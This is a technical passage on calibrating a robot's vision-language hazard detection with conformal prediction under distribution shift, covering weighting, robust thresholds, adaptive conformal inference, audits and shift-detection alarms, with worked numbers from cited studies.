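Calibrating on a larger unit fixes some of these problems. Worst-step calibration, for example, treats each drive as one case, which avoids the problem of near-identical consecutive frames.

A new building poses the same problem on a larger scale, because all the drives through one hospital count as only one example of a hospital. Suppose an engineer has labelled hazards in 19 hospitals. For each hospital, she finds the lowest threshold at which the robot catches at least 95% of the hazards, and then she uses the highest of the 19 thresholds. By the rank argument, the robot has a 95% chance of catching at least 95% of a similar sample of hazards in a twentieth hospital. The guarantee requires the hospitals to be exchangeable, so it doesn't extend to a school or a private home.

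If the prompt or model version changes, the bound is no longer guaranteed, whichever unit the engineer chose for calibration. Her old labels remain correct because they describe the floor, so she can run the new prompt or model on her stored images and compute a new threshold. At 4.4 seconds per answer, 1,000 images take about 73 minutes. If she rents a model that its provider may update without notice, she has to repeat this regularly. Changing the camera takes more work because the stored images don't show what the new camera would have recorded.

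The robot's own filter also changes which scenes the robot sees, and every new threshold changes them again.

### Weighting scenes by how common they are in the new building

Suppose the engineer has 200 calibration hazards, 160 in bright corridors and 40 in dim ones. Her threshold misses 1% of hazards in bright corridors and 21% in dim ones, which is 5% overall. In a new building where half the hazards are in dim corridors, the same threshold misses 11%.

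Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting the calibration scores. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability of scene x in the new building divided by its probability in the calibration data. For a new scene x, calibration score i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The remaining weight, which belongs to the new scene, goes to a score of infinity because that scene's true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

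In the example, each bright scene has a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each dim scene has a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For a new dim corridor, the ratios add up to 202.5, including 2.5 for the corridor itself. Scenes with scores above the threshold may account for at most 5% of that total, or about 10.1. The corridor's 2.5 counts toward this limit, which leaves about 7.6, enough for three dim calibration scenes. The unweighted rule allows nine calibration scores above the threshold, and most of them would come from dim scenes. Weighting therefore raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets.

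Weighting also makes the calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common estimate of its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 128 here and would be 44 if 95% of the new hazards were in dim corridors. The threshold becomes infinite if the new scene is much more common in the new building than in the calibration data. With 200 calibration scenes whose ratios add up to 200, this happens when it is more than about 10.5 times as common.

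The method assumes that the right hazard judgment for a given image is the same where the robot was calibrated and where it now operates. This assumption fails if, for example, a sheen on the floor meant polish in the old hospital but means water in the new one.

The engineer must also know the ratio, which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. This requires no hazard labels. If the classifier assigns a case probability p of being new, the case's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. They tested the method on aircraft wing noise measurements with five features per case and a coverage target of 90%. Under a simulated shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

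A camera image has far more than five features, and a classifier might tell two buildings apart by their paint alone. Nearly all the weights would then be close to zero or enormous. Even with five features, one classifier was completely certain in about 2% of cases, so the researchers capped its probabilities to avoid infinite weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest an easier way to estimate the ratio when one simple factor causes the whole shift. If only the light level differs between two buildings, the engineer can use light readings and ignore the images. But a new home usually differs in its floors and furniture too.

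If only the mix of bright and dim corridors changes, a separate threshold for each kind works without weights. Hazard types may also become more or less common but look the same as before, which is called label shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues use weights for this case, but class-conditional thresholds, one per hazard type, work without them.

### How much coverage can a shift remove?

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage without assuming any particular kind of shift. Before looking at the data, the engineer gives each calibration scene a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for scenes she expects to resemble the new ones. The new scene has a weight of 1. If the scenes are independent,

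coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ 2wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration score i and the new score. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose an engineer has 300 calibration scenes from a hospital at a total variation distance of 0.3 from the robot's new conditions, and 100 from a hospital at a distance of 0.02. If she weights all the scenes equally, coverage could fall by up to 46 percentage points, so a 95% guarantee drops to 49%. If she gives the first hospital's scenes zero weight, the loss is at most 4 points and the guarantee is 91%. She can restore the 95% guarantee by calibrating for a 1% error rate, which sets the threshold at the highest score among the remaining 100 scenes.

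If a building changes gradually, an engineer can give older calibration scenes less weight. Reducing the weight by 1% per scene keeps the total weight below 99, however many scenes she collects. At 5% per scene, the total stays below 19, the minimum needed for a finite threshold at a 5% error rate, so the threshold is infinite.

The distances in the bound are between scores. New paint changes every image of a corridor, but if the VLM's hazard scores stay the same, the distance is zero and coverage is unaffected. To measure the distance in a new home, the engineer would have to find and label real hazards there and get their scores. Barber and colleagues expect rough knowledge of the shift to be enough for choosing sensible weights, but the engineer can't tell from it how much coverage remains.

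### A threshold for every nearby distribution

Cauchois and colleagues instead raise the threshold enough to cover every distribution of scores within a chosen distance ρ of the calibration scores. One of their distances is the chi-square divergence, half the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where w is now the likelihood ratio for scores. If a threshold has coverage β under the calibration conditions, its lowest possible coverage within distance ρ is

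β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

or zero if this is negative. To guarantee 95%, the engineer finds the β for which this expression equals 0.95 and uses the ordinary threshold for coverage β.

| Distance ρ | Lowest coverage with the ordinary 95% threshold | β needed for 95% | Fewest calibration hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 91.9% | 97.3% | 36 |
| 0.1 | 85.3% | 99.1% | 115 |
| 0.28 | 78.7% | 99.6% | 262 |
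| 1 | 64.2% | 99.9% | 838 |

The change from 20% to 50% dim corridors corresponds to a distance of at most 0.28. Coverage fell to 89% under this change, well above the worst case of 78.7%, which accounts for every shift of that size. Guarding against all of these shifts makes the prediction sets larger and adds needless constraints.

The formula doesn't determine ρ, so the engineer has to choose it. Cauchois and colleagues propose a heuristic that searches the calibration data for large groups of similar cases with poor coverage, then picks a ρ that protects those groups. This assumes that future shifts will be no worse than the variation already in the data. Photographs taken in daylight, for example, are of little use for predicting how far scores will move at night.

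The chi-square distance is also infinite if the new scores fall in a range where no calibration scores did. Other distances measure how far the scores move. If each score rises by at most r, the engineer can add r to the threshold. For example, if r = 0.05, raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.93 lowers the minimum probability at which the robot includes "hazard" from 12% to 7%.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this kind of correction but state that r can't be known without prior knowledge of the shift. They estimate r from a few runs in the new environment or, if there are none, from similar environments. To keep r small, they first adapt the calibration data using a quantity the robot can observe. A generative model learns how prediction errors depend on that quantity, then produces synthetic scores for the quantity's current value.

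The simulated vehicle shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, and the observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. Five of the ten environments supplied training data for the generative model, and the other five were new to it. When the vehicle planned its route only at the start, it had collisions whether it used fixed calibration data or synthetic data alone. With the added margin, coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments and the vehicle was almost always safe. An engineer could try light level as the observed quantity for a VLM, but would still need labelled hazards at several light levels.

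### Local calibration from images

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) applies separate thresholds to a robot whose motion depends on the floor. Its method, OCULAR, calibrates predictions of where the robot will be one step later. It takes a depth image and an image with a label for every pixel, and projects both onto a floor plan of the area ahead. A neural network compresses the plan into six numbers. A decision tree then uses these numbers, the robot's velocity and its planned acceleration to group situations with similar prediction errors. OCULAR builds the tree from 70% of the calibration data and uses the rest to set a threshold for each group.

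The researchers simulated a point-like robot on four maps with normal and slippery floors. The motion model was right for normal floors, but on slippery ones the robot moved 30% farther than predicted. For each map, OCULAR used calibration data only from the other three. The table gives the range over the four maps, with a 90% target and 30 runs per map.

| Method | Data from the tested map | Coverage, normal floor | Coverage, slippery floor | Runs completed safely |
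|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | None | 89.9–90.0% | 6.4% | 0–33% |
| One threshold | Yes | 100% | 61.8–71.6% | 0% |
| Groups by position | Yes | 90.6–91.4% | 93.4–93.9% | 100% |
| OCULAR | None | 90.5–91.2% | 91.0–93.8% | 100% |

With a single threshold, the prediction regions on normal floors were 40 to 53 times as large as necessary, and every plan the robot considered seemed to end in a collision. OCULAR's regions were at most 15% larger than the ideal on either floor. In a more realistic simulator with snow-covered roads, OCULAR's coverage on the slippery parts was 90.1–91.0%.

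The new maps rearranged floors that the calibration data already contained. Marques and Berenson assume that ice is equally slippery everywhere, that the robot has already driven on some, and that the image labels are correct. Their guarantee covers only the next step, and coverage fell below the target with some settings of the network and the tree. For hazards, similar groups might let a robot use one threshold for matt floors and another for glossy ones. A type of floor missing from the calibration data would still be assigned to an existing group and get a threshold computed from other floors.

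### When the controller causes the shift

All these corrections treat the new conditions as given, but a robot's controller partly creates those conditions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address a circular problem in which the margin r that a filter leaves for errors in its motion model also changes those errors. In one of their simulations, a quadcopter with a larger margin braked more sharply, which increased the model's errors.

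Ordinary weighted conformal prediction doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the new distribution is independent of the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a weighted method for feedback covariate shift, where the new distribution depends on the calibration data. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that weighted methods usually have to estimate probability ratios, which can reduce coverage.

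Their own method works in rounds. In round j, the robot makes a set of runs with margin rⱼ, and conformal prediction gives a bound qⱼ on the largest error in a run. The next margin must satisfy

rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + κ|rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|

where κ limits how much a run's largest error can change when the margin changes by one unit. The extra term covers any increase in error that the new margin itself causes. If rⱼ is 0.20 metres per second, qⱼ is 0.15 and κ is 0.3, the smallest valid margin is (0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20)/1.3, or about 0.16. The robot then makes new runs with that margin, and the process repeats. With high probability over the calibration runs, the error in the next round stays within the margin in at least a share 1 − α of runs.

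The test used a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs in each of 20 rounds and a target of 90%. The margin settled within about two rounds. The table shows results for the last round, based on 500 further runs.

| Method | Margin | Runs with error within margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
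| Recalibrate each round, without κ | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round, with κ | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Increasing the margin by only 6% raised coverage from 66.8% to 99.8%, so the errors must have been tightly clustered. All three margins prevented every collision in this maze. The results therefore support the error bound but don't show that the κ term makes a robot safer.

The method depends on a valid κ, and deriving one requires limits on how quickly the robot's true motion changes with its position and commands. The derived value grows exponentially with the length of the run, but the proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below 1/3. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, addressed shift caused by interaction, such as pedestrians stepping aside for a robot.

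For a VLM, κ would have to limit how much a drive's worst hazard score can change when the filter alters the route. Such a limit is hard to justify because moving a few centimetres can bring a reflection into view and reverse the model's answer. The engineer can still alternate between recording drives and recalibrating until the threshold stops changing. This is the third method in the table, and it ended slightly below its target.

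### Unrecognisable hazards and a confident model

Some changes in conditions lower the model's confidence. If it assigns a 40% probability of hazard to a wet floor in dim light, the prediction set may contain both "hazard" and "safe", so the robot requests help or keeps its distance. This makes the robot slow and its requests frequent, but staff can at least see that something has changed.

The worst shift makes hazards unrecognisable while the model stays confident. Suppose the new building has dark, glossy floors on which the VLM can't detect water, so it gives both wet and dry floors a 2% probability of being hazardous. For a wet floor, the label "hazardous" then has a score of 0.98, which is above the threshold of 0.88, so the prediction set contains only "safe". The robot misses every wet floor, although it was calibrated for 95% coverage, and drives on at full speed without asking for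 help.

None of the three corrections solves this. Weighting has little effect if the wet floors look like dry floors from the calibration data. Barber and colleagues' bound correctly allows for a near-total loss of coverage, but the engineer can't detect that loss without labels. A robust threshold of 0.98 would catch the water but also close off every dry floor.

It is unclear how often VLMs fail this way on physical hazards, but the small VLM that Xiao and colleagues tested stayed fairly confident even without the images.

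A scene-novelty test can catch some of these shifts. For example, the engineer can use an image model to measure how far each calibration image is from its nearest match in a separate collection of familiar images. The robot then flags a new image if its distance ranks among the highest 5%. By the rank argument, the test flags at most 5% of familiar scenes on average. A drive with 137 queries should produce about seven flags, and 60 flags would suggest a new camera, new lighting or an unfamiliar floor. Barber and colleagues also cite sequential tests, which accumulate evidence against exchangeability as cases arrive.

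The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, and nothing guarantees that the test will flag a changed scene. It may also flag changes that don't matter, such as new paint. If the robot treats every flagged scene as dangerous, it may be unable to move in a freshly painted building where its hazard judgments are still correct.

The test can also miss the changes that matter most. If the image model doesn't register a clear film of water, it will place a wet floor as close to the familiar images as a dry one. Measuring novelty with the VLM's internal activations carries the same risk, because the test may miss what the VLM misses.

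To test whether the robot still recognises hazards, the engineer needs labelled examples from the new building. She can stage them by pouring water and laying cables in different places, as long as the staged hazards resemble those that occur there. If the robot catches all of 59 independent hazards, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar hazards. If it misses several, she can use the same 59 scenes to compute a new threshold.

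## Can a deployed robot recalibrate when nobody tells it which constraints were wrong?

A threshold calibrated on staged hazards suits the building and the day on which they were staged. If conditions keep changing, the robot has to adjust the threshold while it works. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which does this with a one-line rule. The rule requires feedback after each hazard on whether the prediction set contained it.

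### A threshold that follows its own errors

ACI keeps a working error rate αₜ and sets the threshold at the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores. After each labelled hazard, it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set omitted the hazard and 0 if it didn't. With a target of α = 0.1 and a step size of η = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and a catch raises it by 0.005. Nine catches cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level when the robot misses one hazard in ten.

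αₜ can't drift far. At or below zero, the threshold is infinite, so the robot admits every answer, can't miss, and αₜ rises. Above 1, the sets are empty, every hazard counts as a miss, and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up T updates gives

average error − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/(ηT)

and so

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT)

If α₁ is also 0.1, the average error can differ from the target by up to 0.19 after 100 labelled hazards and 0.019 after 1,000. Nearly all of that margin allows for too few errors. Since αₜ starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.15, the robot can miss at most three more hazards than its target allows, for a total of 13 in 100 or 103 in 1,000.

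The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the bound still holds in a new building or with a new model. The proof does rely on infinite thresholds, at which the robot imposes every constraint it can. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses ACI for robot safety, states the bound only for an unrestricted αₜ, not for one confined to a range such as 0.01 to 0.5, which an engineer might want in order to avoid infinite thresholds.

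Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of twelve stocks. They show four where a fixed threshold clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, varying about as much as expected from chance alone.

### A good average and fourteen misses in a row

Suppose the robot catches 100 hazards in a row. αₜ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the threshold falls. Then the lighting changes, and every hazard scores higher than any in the calibration set. The robot misses the next 14 hazards before αₜ drops below zero. Its average error is 14 misses in 114 hazards, or 12.3%, which satisfies the bound.

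With η = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the same change causes 34 misses in a row because the threshold reacts more slowly. A large step size makes the threshold react faster but also makes the sets swing between very small and very large.

As with ordinary coverage, the robot could meet a 10% target without using its camera, by imposing every possible constraint in nine corridors out of ten and none in the tenth. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) deliberately output full and empty sets in these proportions during special training rounds, and the long-run rate stays on target.

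### Missed hazards are silent

An investor learns a stock's volatility the next day, but a robot that drives through a clear film of water may never detect its mistake. Needless constraints are easier to notice because the robot stalls in front of people. Suppose a robot imposes 50 needless constraints in a month and misses ten hazards, and staff report 90% of the needless constraints but only 10% of the missed hazards. The engineer receives 45 reports of needless constraints and one of a missed hazard, although the true ratio is five to one.

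Learning from the answers to the robot's own questions is worse. The robot asks about a hazard only if "hazard" is in its prediction set, so it counts every hazard it learns about as a catch. After 100 confirmed hazards, αₜ has again risen to 0.6. If the building's hazards resemble the calibration set, the robot now misses about 60% of them, but its log contains no misses.

Human interventions correct only part of this. Suppose the robot learns of every catch, but staff step in for only a fifth of the misses. ACI relaxes the threshold until misses make up 10% of the recorded outcomes, when the true miss rate is about 36%. If the robot learned only from interventions, every recorded outcome would be a miss, and it would end up treating every corridor as hazardous.

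Some conformal methods work with partial feedback, though usually more than a robot gets. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) assumes that the true answer becomes known only if the prediction set contains it, as when someone searching for a document can pick it only from the results. In that setting, getting no answer shows that the set missed it, but for a robot in a corridor it could equally mean that the floor was dry. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the semi-bandit setting to data that change over time, but misses that produce no feedback remain a problem.

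### Correcting for labels that arrive by chance

If labels arrive at random with a known probability pₜ, the robot can give each one more weight. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) adjust the threshold q directly, which keeps it finite:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (η/pₜ)(errₜ − α)

when a label arrives, and no change otherwise. They tested the rule on a robot arm that had learned to wipe along a line with a sponge. When the human expert switched to a zigzag, the robot asked for more help than one that relied on disagreement within an ensemble, and it learned the new movement faster.

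The probability of feedback, pₜ, can depend on the image and on past events, but not on whether the robot was right. If staff notice every constraint the robot catches but only a fifth of those it misses, no single pₜ is correct for both cases, and the correction fails. Zhao and colleagues' robot also asks for feedback mainly when its uncertainty is high, so after a confident mistake it depends on someone happening to intervene.

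Even with a valid pₜ, chance can leave a long run of misses unlabelled. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) therefore states its bound as an expectation over which labels arrive. For the simple rule above, with scores between 0 and 1, η = 0.05 and one label in ten, the expected error rate is within 0.03 of the target after 1,000 hazards, compared with 0.021 if every label arrives. But at that labelling rate, each labelled miss raises the threshold by 0.45, nearly half the range of scores. Zhao and colleagues point out that these guarantees concern the long run, while robots work for limited periods.

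### CoSMO: labels from a larger model

CoSMO gives each obstacle the widest clearance that any plausible label requires. It avoids selective feedback by getting labels for everything near the robot at every step. The labels come from a stronger model on a remote server or from a person, and they arrive τ steps late.

The delayed labels also add hazards to the robot's dictionary. This would disrupt a score based on probabilities, because each new label lowers the probabilities of the others. Wang and colleagues' method, CoSMO, instead uses the distance between the embedding of a map cell and the embedding of a label, which stays the same however many labels the dictionary contains. As the dictionary grew from one label to four, the coverage of a probability-based method with a fixed threshold fell from 100% to zero, while CoSMO's stayed near 90%.

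At each step, the score is the largest distance between any cell within 0.6 metres of the robot and that cell's true label, so one threshold covers all the nearby label sets together. When labels for an earlier step arrive, ACI compares that step's score with the current threshold. The usual long-run bound holds for this comparison whatever the delay, but the robot needs correct sets when it moves. For that, Wang and colleagues prove that the long-run rate of safety violations is at most

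α + τΔ + 2ε

where Δ limits how much the distribution of scores can change in one step, and ε allows for dependence on past errors. With α = 10%, a delay of ten steps, Δ = 0.5% and ε = 1%, the limit is 17%. The theorem applies only once the dictionary contains the labels of all nearby hazards.

The main test used 2,195 simulated episodes in scanned buildings. The robot had to find a series of objects while staying outside margins of up to half a metre around tables, cabinets, chests of drawers, showers and televisions. Entering one of these margins counted as a semantic collision and ended the episode. The path score is the shortest route's length divided by the length of the route taken, with failures counted as zero.

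| Method | Found all targets | Semantic collisions | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 11.3% | 25.5% | 0.071 |
| Most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% | 0.103 |
| Largest margin for every obstacle | 8.7% | 8.9% | 0.053 |
| CoSMO, true labels | 13.8% | 9.8% | 0.081 |
| CoSMO, full dictionary from the start | 10.4% | 9.4% | 0.059 |
| CoSMO, labels from Grounding-DINO | 16.5% | 10.5% | 0.097 |

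CoSMO had 61.6% fewer collisions than the geometry-only robot, but most of that gain came from using a VLM, not from calibration. Using the VLM's most likely label cut the collision rate by 12.4 percentage points, and the calibrated sets cut it by another 3.3. Giving every obstacle the largest margin prevented slightly more collisions than CoSMO without any calibration, but the robot found its targets less often. In all six conditions, most episodes ended with neither success nor a collision, and a robot that gets stuck has fewer chances to collide.

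A smaller test with 330 episodes casts doubt on whether label coverage mattered much. With coverage targets of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, CoSMO's collision rates were 9.1%, 9.4%, 10.0% and 8.2%. These differ by only a few episodes, even though the lowest target allows the sets to be wrong 80% of the time. With a fixed conformal threshold, the rates were between 10.0% and 12.4%. At the 80% target, CoSMO with labels from Grounding-DINO, an object detector, had a collision rate of 13.0%. Wang and colleagues describe this as better than using the most likely label, although that had a lower rate of 12.4%.

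Delays of up to 100 steps had little effect on collisions, which stayed between 10.0% and 10.9%, though coverage fluctuated more. The building's layout mattered more. Compared with using the most likely label, CoSMO reduced collisions from 12.5% to 7.5% in an open building, but only from 26.0% to 23.0% in a cramped one.

On a real four-legged robot, Grounding-DINO supplied the labels with a delay of less than half a second. The label sets reached 90.73% coverage, but the robot found its target in only 14 of 30 trials and had a semantic collision in five, or 16.67%. High coverage is compatible with these results because each trial has many steps at which a label set can be wrong. With only 30 trials, the true collision rate could be from about 6% to 35%. Wang and colleagues give no hardware collision rate for the other methods, so the trials don't show how many collisions CoSMO prevented.

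When no known label fits an obstacle, its prediction set is empty and CoSMO adds no semantic margin, so the newest hazards get the least protection. Wang and colleagues tried margins of 0.2 and 0.5 metres for such obstacles and found no consistent benefit. At most 6.5% of collisions involved a category the robot hadn't yet discovered. But all five categories were common furniture, which a robot discovers quickly, so this result may not apply to rarer hazards, such as a wet-floor sign that the robot meets once a month. In theory, the largest margin is the better choice because it extends the guarantee to every obstacle with an empty set. Even then, an unfamiliar object that resembles a known harmless one can get too little clearance.

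### When the judge is wrong

A model that supplies labels acts as a judge of the robot's constraints, and ACI drives the error rate that the judge reports to the target. Let a be the chance that the judge reports a miss when there was none, and b the chance that it overlooks a real one. The true miss rate then settles at

(α − a)/(1 − a − b)

If the judge overlooks 60% of the robot's misses and never reports a false one, a 10% target leads to a true miss rate of 25%. This could realistically happen when both models have trouble with the same clear puddles. If the judge instead overlooks 10% of misses and falsely reports a miss in 10% of the other cases, false reports alone are enough to reach the target, so ACI raises the threshold until the robot misses nothing and avoids nearly everything. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone saw a similar effect in image classification, where randomly reversed feedback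 made prediction sets grow larger and larger. Their bound on the resulting error includes the difference between the number of overlooked misses and the number of false reports.

If the engineer knew a and b, she could correct for them. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage gap when label errors are uniform and their rate is known, but a judge that misses mainly faint puddles doesn't make uniform errors. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone use full and empty sets to measure a judge's mistakes, because a full set is always right and an empty one always wrong. An empty set of hazards, however, is right if the floor is dry, so the engineer has to use scenes with known hazards. Without true labels, she can certify only how often the judge disagrees with the robot.

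### Random human audits

An audit can find silent misses if it includes scenes where the robot was confident. Suppose the robot marked 9,000 scenes as safe last month without asking. The engineer has people check a random 180 of them (2%), and they find three missed hazards. Each stands for 50 scenes, so she estimates 150 misses in total, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30 to 430. The auditors have to inspect the floor itself soon after the robot passes, because water that the VLM couldn't see may also be invisible to a person looking at the same image.

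Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, turn such audits into a certificate that she can check at any time. To test whether a threshold's error rate is below θ, she starts with a value of 1. For every scene, she multiplies it by

1 + λ(θ − L·R/q)

where q is the chance of an audit, L is 1 if one took place, R is 1 if the threshold produced a miss, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true error rate is θ or higher, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. Once it does, she can adopt the threshold.

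With θ = 5% and a 10% chance of auditing each scene, certification takes at least 598 scenes, about 60 of them audited, and every audit has to be clean. But θ is a share of all scenes, including those without hazards. If 2% of scenes contain a hazard and the robot may miss 5% of those, θ is 0.1%, and certification requires about 3,000 clean audits. The auditor can check suspicious scenes more often, provided every scene keeps some chance of an audit. The certificate also assumes that scenes keep coming from one distribution, which ACI doesn't require.

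*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and never checks a prediction the system acted on. At each step, the system either outputs a prediction set or, at random, requests the true answer instead. It uses each answer to calculate how every candidate threshold would have performed. Over T steps, it requests the answer in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% for 1,000 steps and 1% for a million.

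The guarantee is weak until the system has run for many steps. Under the error bound that Skalse and colleagues prove, a system choosing among 11 thresholds could fall short of its coverage setting by as much as 41 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 4.1 points after a million. The VLM in the hospital corridor would have to run continuously for about 51 days to process a million queries. Coverage here again includes scenes without hazards, so the engineer would have to calculate the miss rate separately.

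### Combining a few true labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge to label most scenes and human auditors to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge finds misses in 2% of 10,000 scenes. In a separate random sample of 200, it finds them in 2.5%, and human auditors find them in 5.5%. The judge's rate in the sample is three points too low, so adding three points to the original 2% gives a corrected estimate of 5%. This works with any judge, though a poor one saves few human labels. Without the correction, confidence intervals that treated model predictions as true labels failed to contain the right value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

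*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to raise an alarm when a model's average error exceeds a limit. It builds on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which uses only true labels and ignores harmless changes. Both methods limit the chance of a false alarm without assuming that a judge is accurate.

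In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images and gave their monitor one true label and 15 model labels per step. The error passed its limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only true labels raised it at step 800. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a second test, on a model answering questions, the error passed its limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. With the model labels, the alarm came somewhat earlier, but both monitors still needed more than a hundred true labels after the error passed its limit.

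*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate the first model's errors without true labels from deployment. Zhang and colleagues object that the false-alarm guarantees of such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check. To work for hazards, the second model would have to recognise scenes where the VLM is confidently wrong.

### Alarms that need no labels

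A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence that the robot's images have changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of bets. Each new image gets a p-value, roughly the share of images at least as unusual. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that p-values will be small, so each p-value p multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the images haven't changed. Nine images in a row with p = 0.1 are enough to trigger it, since 1.4⁹ is about 20.7.

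Consecutive frames would break this guarantee, because nine views of one odd doorway could set off the alarm in a familiar building. The engineer can avoid that by using one image per drive. Over many drives, she also has to choose what to compare new images with. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that if the comparison set includes all images so far, those taken after a change gradually make the new conditions look normal. A fixed comparison set avoids this. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses one, but it tests the 5% limit for repeated use only by experiment and doesn't prove it.

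Like the scene-novelty test, an alarm that uses no labels is evidence about the images, not about missed hazards. Prinster and colleagues describe a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If a new microbe makes children much sicker, the patients' ages stay the same, and only a test that also uses the outcomes can detect the change.

An alarm also doesn't provide the labels needed to set a new threshold. Until the engineer has labelled hazards under the new conditions, the robot can give every obstacle the largest margin, though it will complete fewer tasks, as in the CoSMO simulations.
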